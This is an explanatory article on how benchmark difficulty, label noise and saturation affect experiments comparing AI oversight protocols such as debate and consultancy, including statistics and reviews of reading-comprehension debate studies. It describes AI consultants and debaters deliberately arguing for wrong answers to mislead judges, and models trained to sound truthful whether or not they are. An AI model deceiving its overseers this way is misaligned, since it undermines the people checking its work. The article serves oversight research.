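# Benchmark difficulty and saturation in experiments that compare AI oversight protocols

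## How oversight protocols are compared

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how a person or a weaker AI model can accurately judge the work of a more capable AI. Researchers design oversight protocols, which are fixed procedures that determine what the judge sees before giving a verdict. Two of the best known are debate, in which two AIs argue in front of the judge, and consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. To compare protocols, researchers run them on a benchmark, a set of questions with an answer key, and count how often the judge reaches the right verdict. This count also depends on how hard the questions are, both for the AI that argues and for the judge. If the questions are too easy for either of them, a good protocol and a poor one can get the same score.

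Oversight of this kind is needed because of how companies train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that earn high ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell a good output from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that when raters can't, training teaches the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. They call such a model an unreliable expert: it has access to the truth but may not report it. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation, on which someone who doesn't understand the science can't give useful feedback. The same difficulty arises after training, when the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept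 one model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes.

Oversight protocols are hard to test because they matter most when nobody can tell whether the judge is right. The usual workaround is "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. It uses an AI that is more capable than a group of non-experts but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts use the AI under some protocol, and researchers check their answers against the experts' answers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the design by replacing the experts with a fixed answer key and the non-experts with a weaker language model, which makes each run cheaper and faster. This limits the test to questions that somebody has already answered, so researchers must assume that a protocol that works on them also works on questions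 nobody has answered.

The experimenter also has to make the judge weaker than the AI it judges. One way is to hide information from the judge, such as the story that a reading comprehension question is about. Another is to use a smaller model as the judge. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) add a third way, which is to give a calculator to the arguing AI but not to the judge.

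### One question, four procedures

The programming contest problem "Construct a tree" illustrates how oversight protocols differ. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used it in an experiment in which one Alibaba language model, Qwen3.5-122B, argued and a smaller one, Qwen3.5-35B, judged.

In this problem, a tree is a set of nodes in which every node except the root has one parent. The size of a node's subtree is the number of nodes in it, including the node itself and everything below it. Given two numbers, *n* and *s*, the program must build a tree of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, with as little branching as possible, or print "No" if no such tree exists. The sum is largest, at *n*(*n* + 1)/2, when the nodes form a single chain. It is smallest, at 2*n* − 1, when all the other nodes hang directly from the root, because the root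 contributes *n* and each of the others contributes 1. With three nodes, the only possible sums are 5 and 6.

The larger model wrote a program that prints "No" when *s* is below *n* or above *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The lower limit is too low, so given *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, the program prints "Yes" and builds a star whose subtree sizes add up to 5, not 3. The program passes only 4 of the 10 hidden tests, which serve as the answer key, so the correct verdict is "incorrect".

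In direct question answering, the judge model receives only the problem and writes its own program. The experimenters run the hidden tests and record whether the program passes. The judge model does not evaluate anyone else's work, so the result measures how hard the problem is for that model, and only indirectly how well it judges.

Next, the judge receives the problem and the larger model's program, without any argument for or against it. This time the judge gives a verdict of correct or incorrect, and the experimenters record whether it agrees with the tests. On this problem, the judge worked through the three sample inputs in the problem statement and one trivial case with two nodes, then accepted the program. Because the program was wrong, this is recorded as a false positive.

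Consultancy adds speeches in which the larger model defends its program. In the original version, the judge can ask questions between speeches, but Elasky and his co-authors left the questions out after a trial in which they made no significant difference. The record is still one verdict, checked against the tests, but the judge now sees additional material, all of which favours the program. For instance, a consultant could walk the judge through the sample inputs again, since the program handles those correctly.

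Debate adds a second AI. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, hoping that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In the version used here, the AI that wrote the program is the proposer, and the second AI is a critic that agrees or disagrees with it. The critic argued from the star shape that the program's lower limit was wrong. The judge worked out the limit for itself and then tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, an input that neither AI had run. It found the sum of 5 and rejected the program, which counts as a correct rejection. The experimenters also check the critic's position against the tests to see whether the critic had anything useful to offer.

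The judge evaluates the same program under each procedure, so a changed verdict can't come from a better or worse answer. But Elasky and colleagues chose this transcript to illustrate how a critic can help, so it explains the mechanics of debate but isn't evidence that debate works. To test whether it does, an experimenter has to repeat the exercise on many problems and compare the overall results for each procedure.

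### What the judge decides, and who picks the side

In the tree problem, the judge accepts or rejects one proposed answer. In much of the earlier work, the judge instead chooses between two answers, exactly one of which is correct. Kenton and colleagues make these pairs from multiple-choice questions by keeping the correct option and drawing one wrong option at random. In debate, two AIs then each argue for one of the answers.

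The same score means something different when the judge chooses between two answers than when it accepts or rejects a single answer. A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, so 75% is halfway from guessing to a perfect score. With a single answer, the baseline depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI answers 75% of the questions correctly, a judge that approves every answer also scores 75%. Elasky and Nakasako sometimes use an intermediate format in *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (February 2026), showing the judge two proposed solutions that may both be right or both be wrong.

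Experiments also differ in whether the experimenter assigns the answer an AI defends or the AI chooses it, which is called an open role. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy with assigned roles, giving the consultant a 50% chance of having to argue for the wrong answer. They meant it as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the expert actively tries to mislead. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it considers correct. In Kenton and colleagues' open debate, one debater picks its answer and the other automatically gets the opposite one. Unlike that second debater, the critic in the tree problem was free to agree.

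Consultancy is easier to beat when the consultant is assigned which answer to defend. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues observe that a win for debate over this kind of consultancy shows only that hearing both sides every time is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Assigning answers also changes how much room the test leaves for improvement, which matters when comparing results across tasks.

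Open roles are closer to the way people use AI, but they distort results in a different way. The same paper illustrates this with a hypothetical protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. If the AI is right on 95 out of 100 questions, OpenTrust scores 95%, more than many serious protocols could reach with a weak judge, although it involves no oversight. An accuracy figure from an open-role experiment is therefore hard to interpret without the AI's own success rate.

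Pallavi Sudhir and her or his co-authors would rather drop judge accuracy as the main measure.

One proposed measure is the "agent score difference", which is the score an AI earns when it argues for the true answer minus the score it earns when it argues for the false one. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to a truthful AI's answer and 0.6 to a lying AI's answer, the difference in natural logarithms is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The measure shows whether a protocol rewards honesty, without assuming how often the AI would be honest. Most experiments instead report some form of accuracy, which depends heavily on how difficult the questions are.

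### Describing how hard a test is

An invented benchmark of 200 programming problems is enough to introduce the terms.

The solve rate is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on its own. If the stronger AI solves 150 of the 200 problems and the judge model solves 100, their solve rates are 75% and 50%.

The judge baseline is the judge's accuracy without any argument from the stronger AI. It has two versions that should not be confused, one measured with a proposed answer and one without. Suppose the judge sees 200 proposed programs, with no speeches, and gives the right verdict on 160 of them. Its baseline with a proposed answer is 80%. If it solves 50% of the problems itself, its baseline without a proposed answer is 50%. When the task is a choice between two given answers, the baseline is the judge's accuracy when choosing unaided, which *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs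 Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) calls "naive".

Label noise means errors in the answer key, or in the tests used in place of one. One task in BigCodeBench, a widely used coding benchmark, asks for a series of dates that includes both the start and the end. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the original test required nine, so it failed correct programs. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, are faulty. Some errors come from the way a benchmark was put together and some from older datasets it reuses, according to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), and some questions have no single best answer. If the key is wrong on 4 of the 200 invented problems, the label noise is 2%, and a judge that makes no mistakes scores only 98%.

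Headroom is the difference between a baseline score and the highest score reachable on the same questions. Here the judge's baseline with a proposed answer is 80% and the ceiling is 98%, so a protocol can raise the score by at most 18 percentage points, compared with two points if the baseline were 96%.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated if the top AI models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest reachable score. Five models that all score between 97% and 98% on the invented benchmark would meet both conditions, since the best and the worst differ by two problems. Five models that score between 40% and 41% would meet only the first. The paper calls this stagnation, and better models may still get clearly different scores on the same questions. The same definition can be applied to oversight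 by comparing protocols instead of models.

An average over all 200 problems can hide how much protocols differ on the hard ones, so researchers often sort problems into difficulty tiers. They might run the stronger AI ten times on each problem and call a problem hard if the AI succeeds at most three times. Suppose 30 problems are hard, and the judge reaches six more correct verdicts on them with debate than with consultancy, but the same number on the rest. Debate's advantage is then 20 percentage points within the hard tier and 3 points over the whole benchmark.

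Suppose a judge scores 96% under both consultancy and debate. The critic may have added nothing of value, the proposed answers may have been right so often that the critic had almost no errors to expose, or the judge may have spotted the errors without help. The scores are consistent with all three explanations, so we can't tell from them whether the protocols are equally good or the test was unable to distinguish them.

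## Why a benchmark near its ceiling hides differences

A judge that scores 96% under both consultancy and debate may catch far more errors under one than the other. A short calculation shows how large this difference can be and how many questions an experiment needs to detect it.

The calculation covers experiments in which the judge accepts or rejects one proposed answer. Let *p* be the share of proposed answers that are right, *s* the rate at which the judge accepts right answers, and *f* the false positive rate, which is the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The judge accepts a right answer on a share *ps* of all questions, and rejects a wrong answer on a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). Both verdicts are correct, so

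verdict accuracy = *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*).

If the judge evaluates the same answers under two protocols, *p* stays the same, and subtracting one accuracy from the other leaves

difference in accuracy = *p* × (change in *s*) − (1 − *p*) × (change in *f*).

Suppose the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers under consultancy and 20% under debate, and accepts right answers equally often under both. This pattern is realistic. Where debate helped in Elasky and colleagues' May 2026 experiment, judges accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. If half of the proposed answers are right, the 10-point drop in *f* raises accuracy by 5 percentage points. If 80% are right, accuracy rises by 2 points, and if 95% are right, by half a point. The judge improves equally in all three cases, but on a 200-question benchmark, a half-point gain is only one more correct verdict.

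### Scoring well without judging

A judge that always believes the AI, as in OpenTrust, has the same accuracy as the AI, *p*, which is hard to beat when *p* is 95%. A judge that accepts 95% of the right answers and rejects 70% of the wrong ones catches most of the wrong answers, but its accuracy is only 93.75%, lower than the 95% it would get by approving everything.

The reverse problem occurs when the AI almost always fails. With *p* at 5%, a judge that rejects everything scores 95%. A protocol that helps the judge recognise right answers then barely changes accuracy, because a 10-point rise in *s* adds only half a point. Making a benchmark harder therefore helps only until the AI fails too often. The constant-verdict baseline, which is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, is the score to compare any protocol with.

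Away from these extremes, accuracy can still rise without the judge getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a protocol makes the judge 10 points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. With *p* at 80%, the judge's accuracy rises by 8 − 2 = 6 points, three times the gain from debate in the example above. With *p* at 50%, its accuracy doesn't change.

This is why Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of an F1 score for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. The F1 score for incorrect answers combines the share of the judge's rejections that are justified with the share of incorrect answers that the judge rejects. A judge that accepts everything gets zero on that half, so its macro-F1 is only about 0.49 when *p* is 95%, even though its accuracy is 0.95. But macro-F1 doesn't make up for a shortage of incorrect answers. If a benchmark of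 200 questions yields only ten, half of the score depends heavily on the judge's verdicts on those ten.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Since the judge sees the same questions under both protocols, researchers can compare its verdicts question by question. On most questions the judge is right both times or wrong both times, and these questions don't show which protocol is better. The evidence comes from the discordant pairs, the questions the judge gets right under one protocol and wrong under the other.

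*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the standard test, McNemar's test (1947), with an invented example in which a new method and an old one each attempt 20 problems. Both methods solve seven of the problems, and neither solves four. The new method alone solves eight, and the old method alone solves one. McNemar's test uses only the nine problems that exactly one method solved. If the methods were equally good, each of the nine would be equally likely to go to either method, and a split at least as lopsided as eight to one would occur about 3.9% of the time. That is below the customary 5% level, so the difference counts as statistically significant.

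An experiment can also miss a difference that exists. Its power is the probability of finding a true difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The smallest true difference that an experiment would find that often is its minimum detectable effect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an approximation for McNemar's test:

minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(share of discordant pairs ÷ number of questions).

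The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. The paper applies the formula to two ways of choosing frames from a long video before an AI answers questions about it. Out of 200 questions, only the first method was right on 18 and only the second was right on 17. With these 35 discordant pairs, the minimum detectable effect is 8.3 points, so the experiment would probably have missed a true difference of 5 points.

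The same formula gives the number of questions needed to detect the improvement from debate. As an illustration, suppose that when the proposed answer is wrong, debate corrects the judge's verdict in 15% of cases and makes a correct verdict wrong in 5%. The net gain is the 10 points assumed earlier, and 20% of the wrong answers give discordant pairs. Detecting this gain takes about 2.8² × 0.20 ÷ 0.10² ≈ 157 wrong answers. The experiment therefore needs 314 questions if half of the proposed answers are wrong, and 3,140 if only 5% are.

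| Share of proposed answers that are right | Gain in accuracy from debate | Questions needed if verdicts on right answers never change | Questions needed if 4% of verdicts on right answers flip at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 314 | 377 |
| 80% | 2 points | 785 | 1,413 |
| 95% | 0.5 points | 3,140 | 15,070 |

The last column allows for the possibility that a language model gives different verdicts on the same material from one run to the next. It is calculated as if, by chance, 2% of the verdicts on right answers changed from wrong to right and another 2% from right to wrong. These changes cancel out in the average, but they add discordant pairs that carry no information about the protocols. When 95% of the answers are right, such pairs outnumber the useful ones by almost four to one. Verdicts can change much more often. In the February 2026 experiment by Elasky and Nakasako,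 adding speeches to the proposed answers changed 4.6% of verdicts in one form of consultancy and 21% in the matching form of debate, although those changes were not all random.

*SudoBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on questions of authorisation, reports a "noise fraction" that shows this. It is 0 when all discordant pairs point the same way and 0.5 when they cancel out. In the debate example, it is 0.25 for the wrong answers alone and about 0.45 for the whole benchmark, with 95% of answers right and the random flips included.

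Scores near 100% vary less by chance, but in the debate example the difference between the protocols shrinks much faster than this noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared over 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between two models is usually close to *A*(1 − *A*), where *A* is the accuracy of one of them. On 500 questions, that gives a standard error of about 2.2 points at 50% accuracy and 1 point at 95%, a drop of a little more than half. The difference between the debate example's protocols falls to a tenth of its size as *p* rises from 50% to 95%.

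Running the experiment several times and averaging the results for each question removes some of the noise. Wang finds that the variation from a model answering the same question differently each time is usually larger than the variation from the choice of questions. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them, the difference between their scores has to reach about 11 points to be significant when researchers treat the scores as coming from separate tests. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over repeated runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

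Repeating questions reduces uncertainty only up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that on 198 questions, taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, so further repetition would achieve little. In another of Miller's examples, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Even 1,000 would be too few for the debate example with 95% of answers right. Showing the judge the same ten wrong answers repeatedly also adds no new wrong answers to the test. Researchers still need some repetition because, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out, they can't measure an experiment's noise floor from a single run.

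### Three ceilings and a floor

One reason protocols get similar scores is that the stronger AI gives few wrong answers. If it is right 95% of the time, even a perfect judge scores only 5 percentage points more than one that approves everything.

The judge may also need no help. Suppose half of the proposed answers are wrong, but the judge accepts only 4% of the wrong ones without hearing any argument. A critic can then lower the false positive rate by at most 4 points. Questions that are harder for the AI don't solve this problem if its mistakes are easy to see, as when a program crashes on the sample input. A judge that needs no help and an AI that is rarely wrong can produce the same verdict accuracy, and the AI's own success rate, *p*, helps to distinguish them. A judge baseline of 96% with a proposed answer indicates a capable judge when *p* is 50%, but when *p* is 95% it is only one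 point more than the judge would get by approving everything.

Label noise sets a third ceiling. It lowers the highest possible score and also shrinks the measured difference between protocols. Imagine that an AI answers 960 of 1,000 questions correctly, but errors in the answer key cause 30 of those right answers to be marked wrong. The key then marks 70 answers wrong, of which 30 are right, so even a perfect judge would appear to have a false positive rate of 43%. Suppose again that debate cuts the judge's acceptance of truly wrong answers from 30% to 20%, and that the judge accepts 95% of right answers under both protocols. The measured false positive rate falls from about 58% to 52%, which is little more than half of the real improvement.

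*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* re-examined samples of fifteen older benchmarks considered saturated, and on most of them label noise caused over half of the models' apparent failures. On four, including GSM8K, the share of faulty questions exceeded the error rate reported for leading models. Some failures were genuine, however, and on most of the cleaned benchmarks no model reached 100%. A score that has stopped rising at 95% can therefore reflect errors in the answer key, errors by the model, or both, and the only way to tell is to check the questions.

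The label-noise ceiling is hard to locate. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) shows that agreement between two human graders is too low an estimate of it. Each human grade contains that grader's own errors, and a model can in principle predict an essay's underlying quality more closely than a second grader would. On the paper's two datasets, models often exceeded the agreement between human graders but stayed below the theoretical maximum.

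Scores also have a floor, where the judge can't follow any argument. In the extreme case, it accepts right and wrong answers equally often. If half of the answers are right, it then scores 50% under every protocol, however good or bad the critic is.

A judge can reach this floor without guessing. Elasky and colleagues tested one pairing in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B judged the answers of the larger gpt-oss-120B. In the correct verdicts reviewed under consultancy, the judge had checked the answer itself 67–82% of the time. Once a critic took part, this fell to 16–31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. The judge could still assess answers but made poor use of arguments about them, and debate brought no significant gain. However, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the judge had little to gain even from using the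 critic well. It is therefore unclear whether the judge's poor use of arguments or the critic's limited ability was the main reason debate didn't help.

### Which questions carry information

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for designing exams, explains why both ends of the scale are uninformative. It estimates a test-taker's ability from which questions they answer correctly, taking into account that some questions are harder than others. In the version used by Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, the probability of a correct answer is

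*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. The discrimination, *a*, describes how sharply the chance of success, *P*, rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, *P* is one half.

An answer's Fisher information measures how much it reveals about the test-taker's ability. In this model it equals *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), which is greatest when *P*, the probability of a correct answer, is 50%. It falls to 19% of that maximum when *P* is 95% and to 4% when *P* is 99%, because we learn little from seeing a result that was almost certain. It therefore takes about five questions that a test-taker gets right 95% of the time to learn as much as from one they get right half the time.

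In an oversight experiment, the judge is the test-taker, and its task is to assess a proposed answer. If a protocol raises the judge's ability by a small amount, the chance of a correct verdict rises by that amount times *aP*(1 − *P*). The same increase in ability therefore raises that chance about five times as much on a question the judge gets right half the time as on one it gets right 95% of the time.

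This picture changes somewhat when the judge chooses between two answers, because guessing is right half the time. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) uses a version of the formula that allows for guessing. With a guessing rate of 50%, a question gives the most information when the judge is right about 81% of the time. At 95% accuracy, it gives about half of that maximum, and at 55%, only 9%. Questions on which the judge barely beats chance are therefore even less useful than questions near the ceiling.

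*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that a question can be highly informative at one level of ability and nearly useless at another. Oversight experiments involve two levels of ability, the stronger AI's and the judge's. A question has to be hard enough that the stronger AI sometimes gets it wrong. The error then has to be hard enough to spot that the judge can miss it, but simple enough that the judge understands it once a critic points it out.

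Hofmann and colleagues used the theory to choose questions automatically, giving harder ones to stronger models. They tested this on versions of the language model OLMo2-7B saved during its training. Over the last 30% of training, the model's accuracy on 500 random questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense, showed no consistent improvement. Its estimated ability kept rising when the 500 questions were chosen to be informative, so a benchmark that looks saturated can still contain useful questions. The method also avoided most mislabelled questions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a random set of 100 questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in the selected sets.

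But better statistics can't recover information that was never collected. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) simulated a test that became too easy as the test-takers improved. As the share of perfect scores rose from 0.2% to 24.7%, the rank correlation among the top fifth of test-takers fell from 0.545 to 0.276. Everyone with a perfect score gave the same answers, so no scoring method can rank them. Likewise, if a judge gives the same verdicts under consultancy and debate, no metric will show which protocol is better. Questions that are too hard create a similar limit. Hofmann and colleagues note that questions no model has yet solved all receive the same maximum difficulty, even though some must be harder than others.

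### How much existing benchmarks still distinguish

Most research on how benchmarks lose their ability to distinguish between systems compares models, not oversight protocols. In the largest survey, Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 language benchmarks and rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by its standard error. The closer the result is to zero, the more saturated the benchmark.

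The number of benchmarks counted as saturated depends on a debatable choice. To prevent a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, the survey uses the square root of the number of questions, instead of the number itself, to calculate the standard error. Suppose the best model scores 97% on a 400-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 95%. The benchmark's saturation is then 0.90 on the survey's scale from 0 to 1, which counts as very high. Using the full 400 questions would make it 0.12, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same category, although the ranking remained similar. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

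Age and size predicted saturation most consistently. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so, though the link with size is partly built into the formula. Keeping the test questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks had secret questions.

Looking at individual questions gives a more direct measure. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested twelve models on IndiaFinBench, which has 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. All twelve answered 143 of the questions correctly, and none answered another five, so more than a third of the benchmark did not separate any two models. The paper concludes that choosing questions to cover a subject well is a different aim from choosing questions that distinguish between systems. This affects published rankings. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of models and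 found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

An average solve rate can also be misleading about how many questions are of medium difficulty. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, studied 45,769 programming tasks that one AI model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, had attempted an average of about five times each. The average success rate was 59%, but the model solved 49.8% of the tasks every time and 32.5% never, leaving only 17.7% with mixed results. More attempts would move some tasks into the mixed group.

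Such a collection would supply plenty of right and wrong answers for an oversight experiment, but a judge might not need to examine them. If the AI always solves some tasks and always fails others, a judge can do well by accepting answers to tasks that look easy and rejecting answers to tasks that look hard. Al-Haque and Johnson found that difficulty is predictable. Given a task that the AI solved and one that it didn't, a statistical model could tell which was which about 86% of the time from features such as the size of the codebase and how scattered the required changes were. A judge wouldn't see the required changes, but it could see the codebase. When a task has mixed results, the judge has to examine the answers, because the same task yields both right and wrong ones.

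## Reading comprehension questions selected to be hard

The best-known debate experiments of 2022 to 2024 all took their questions from one dataset, *QuALITY*. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected its 6,737 multiple-choice questions about English texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words, most of them science fiction stories. They wanted questions that nobody could answer by skimming, and their checks for this later gave debate researchers hard questions with a reliable answer key.

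Two groups of readers answered each question. Five people had 40 seconds with the text, long enough to search for a phrase, and then 5 seconds to choose one of four answers. Three to five others read the whole text without a time limit. The untimed readers' majority vote largely determined the correct answer, and the researchers dropped questions that most of these readers found ambiguous or unanswerable. If most of the timed readers chose a wrong answer, the researchers put the question in a subset called HARD, which contains 3,360 questions, about half of the dataset.

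HARD questions are much easier for people who have read the story than for people who haven't. When Pang and colleagues gave a sample to new readers with unlimited time, the majority answer was right on 89.1% of the HARD questions and 97.0% of the others. Label noise probably explains part of this difference. Hurried readers are also likely to get a question wrong when its answer key is wrong or debatable, so a filter that keeps the questions people get wrong also keeps some faulty ones.

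### Hard questions that debate didn't help with

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) reduced each question to the right answer and one wrong answer, chosen because it had fooled hurried readers or because careful readers considered it the best decoy. Fourteen professional writers read the stories and wrote short arguments, each defending one of the two answers with one to three quotations. The 194 judges, all online workers, had 90 seconds per question and could look at the full story. They answered some questions with the story alone, some with the story and quotations, and some with the story, quotations and arguments.

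On the questions whose wrong answer met both criteria, about half of the total, judges scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The quotations helped, but adding arguments brought no further gain. A small sample is unlikely to be the reason, because the released data cover 1,472 questions with three judges per question in each condition, enough to detect a 5-point gain fairly reliably.

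One possible explanation was that the two arguments never responded to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore hired ten writers to add a rebuttal to each argument. They also kept only the most accurate 16 of 32 candidate judges and gave them up to five minutes per verdict. Judges could abstain when unsure. They gave the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after reading the arguments, and 72.2% after also reading the rebuttals. None of the differences was significant. Larger penalties for wrong answers made judges abstain more often, but the arguments still did not help.

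Neither test was saturated. Careful readers reach about 90% on questions like these, so a good protocol had more than 15 points of headroom. The arguments weren't careless either, since the researchers rated their average quality above 7 out of 10. But the judges could read the story themselves, and Michael and colleagues suggest that skimming it may have taught them as much as the arguments did. If so, they had little reason to pay attention to the debaters. A survey in the one-turn experiment fits this explanation. Judges who said they read the quotations were more accurate, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Debate can show an advantage only if the questions are hard and the debaters supply something the judge can't easily get alone.

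### Taking the story away

Michael and colleagues therefore hid the story from the judge, who saw only the arguments and the passages that debaters chose to quote. They also filtered the questions more strictly, keeping HARD questions that every careful reader had answered correctly and dropping those that could be answered from a sentence or two of the story. All the stories were fiction, so general knowledge was little help.

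Before 91% of the debates, the judge gave each of the two answers a probability between 45% and 55%, so the judges were close to guessing. To estimate the ceiling on judge accuracy, the researchers asked the debaters, who had read the stories, whether the official answers were correct. The debaters rated about 10% of the questions as arguable and considered about 3% of the official answers wrong. Counting an arguable question as half right puts the ceiling at about 92.5%, which leaves more than 40 points of headroom.

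The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, losing a few points for every extra round. Consultants had twice the space, so that the judge could receive as much material per round as in a debate.

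Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (*p* = 0.04). This was the first clear success for debate on a realistic task, but the evidence is not very strong. With groups of this size, the minimum detectable effect is about

2.8 × √(0.80 × 0.20 × (1/154 + 1/96)) ≈ 0.15,

where 0.80 is the overall accuracy. The experiment therefore had roughly an even chance of missing a true difference of 10 points. The researchers also introduced consultancy partway through the project, which means that the mix of judges differed between the protocols. When they adjusted for this, the result remained just significant, at *p* = 0.0487.

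Dishonest consultants limited consultancy's accuracy by persuading the judge of the wrong answer 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts under consultancy, the judge had failed to get the decisive passage out of a consultant who had a strong incentive to withhold it. In a debate, the opponent can quote that passage.

The advantage disappeared when OpenAI's GPT-4 argued in place of humans. Human judges then scored 78% in 87 debates and 80% in 76 consultancies, although the questions were similarly hard and the story was still hidden. The main reason seems to be that GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer as a consultant, and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Judges could see through its weak arguments on their own, so an opponent added little. GPT-4 was also a weak opponent, quoting less than half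 as much of the story per round as the human debaters and often repeating quotations.

The comparison with GPT-4 shows that the difficulty of an oversight test depends partly on how well the AI can deceive, since the same question can be harder when the AI defends the wrong answer more skillfully. The comparison's minimum detectable effect was about 18 points, so it doesn't prove that the two protocols were equally good.

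### More persuasive AI debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues tried to make the AI debaters more convincing. Their debaters and consultants ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. For every turn, the model wrote 16 candidate arguments, and another copy that hadn't seen the story picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. They took their questions from the HARD subset, using a filter similar to the one Michael and colleagues used.

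The choice of dataset also helped, because a long story usually contains some passage that makes a tempting wrong answer look right, so a model defending that answer had evidence to cite. On many other benchmarks, a model that had to defend a wrong answer often conceded or pointed out its own mistake, which made the judge's task trivial.

Human judges were 88% accurate with debate and 78% with consultancy, while people who saw only the question and the two answers were 60% accurate. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. The human results for debate and consultancy come from 953 verdicts by 21 judges, but they cover only 47 questions, and the 60% comes from a separate set of 24. A different selection of questions could therefore change all three human figures. Debate's lead over consultancy is more certain than the size of that lead, because Khan and colleagues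 also ran several smaller trials on other questions, and debate did better in every one that compared the two.

| Who argued | Who judged | Judge without help | Consultancy | Debate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (2023) | Humans | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Humans | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
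| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Human judges were about as accurate with the GPT-4 Turbo consultants as with the earlier GPT-4 ones, but accuracy in debates rose by 10 points. The comparison is rough because the questions and judges differed, but it suggests that the debaters had become better at criticizing each other's arguments. In Quanta Magazine, Michael credits Khan's team with making the models "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results".

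Khan and colleagues also varied persuasiveness by changing the model and the number of candidate arguments. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, while more persuasive consultants led to less accurate ones. The difference between the two protocols therefore depends on how persuasive the AI is, and a comparison that uses a weak one may miss it.

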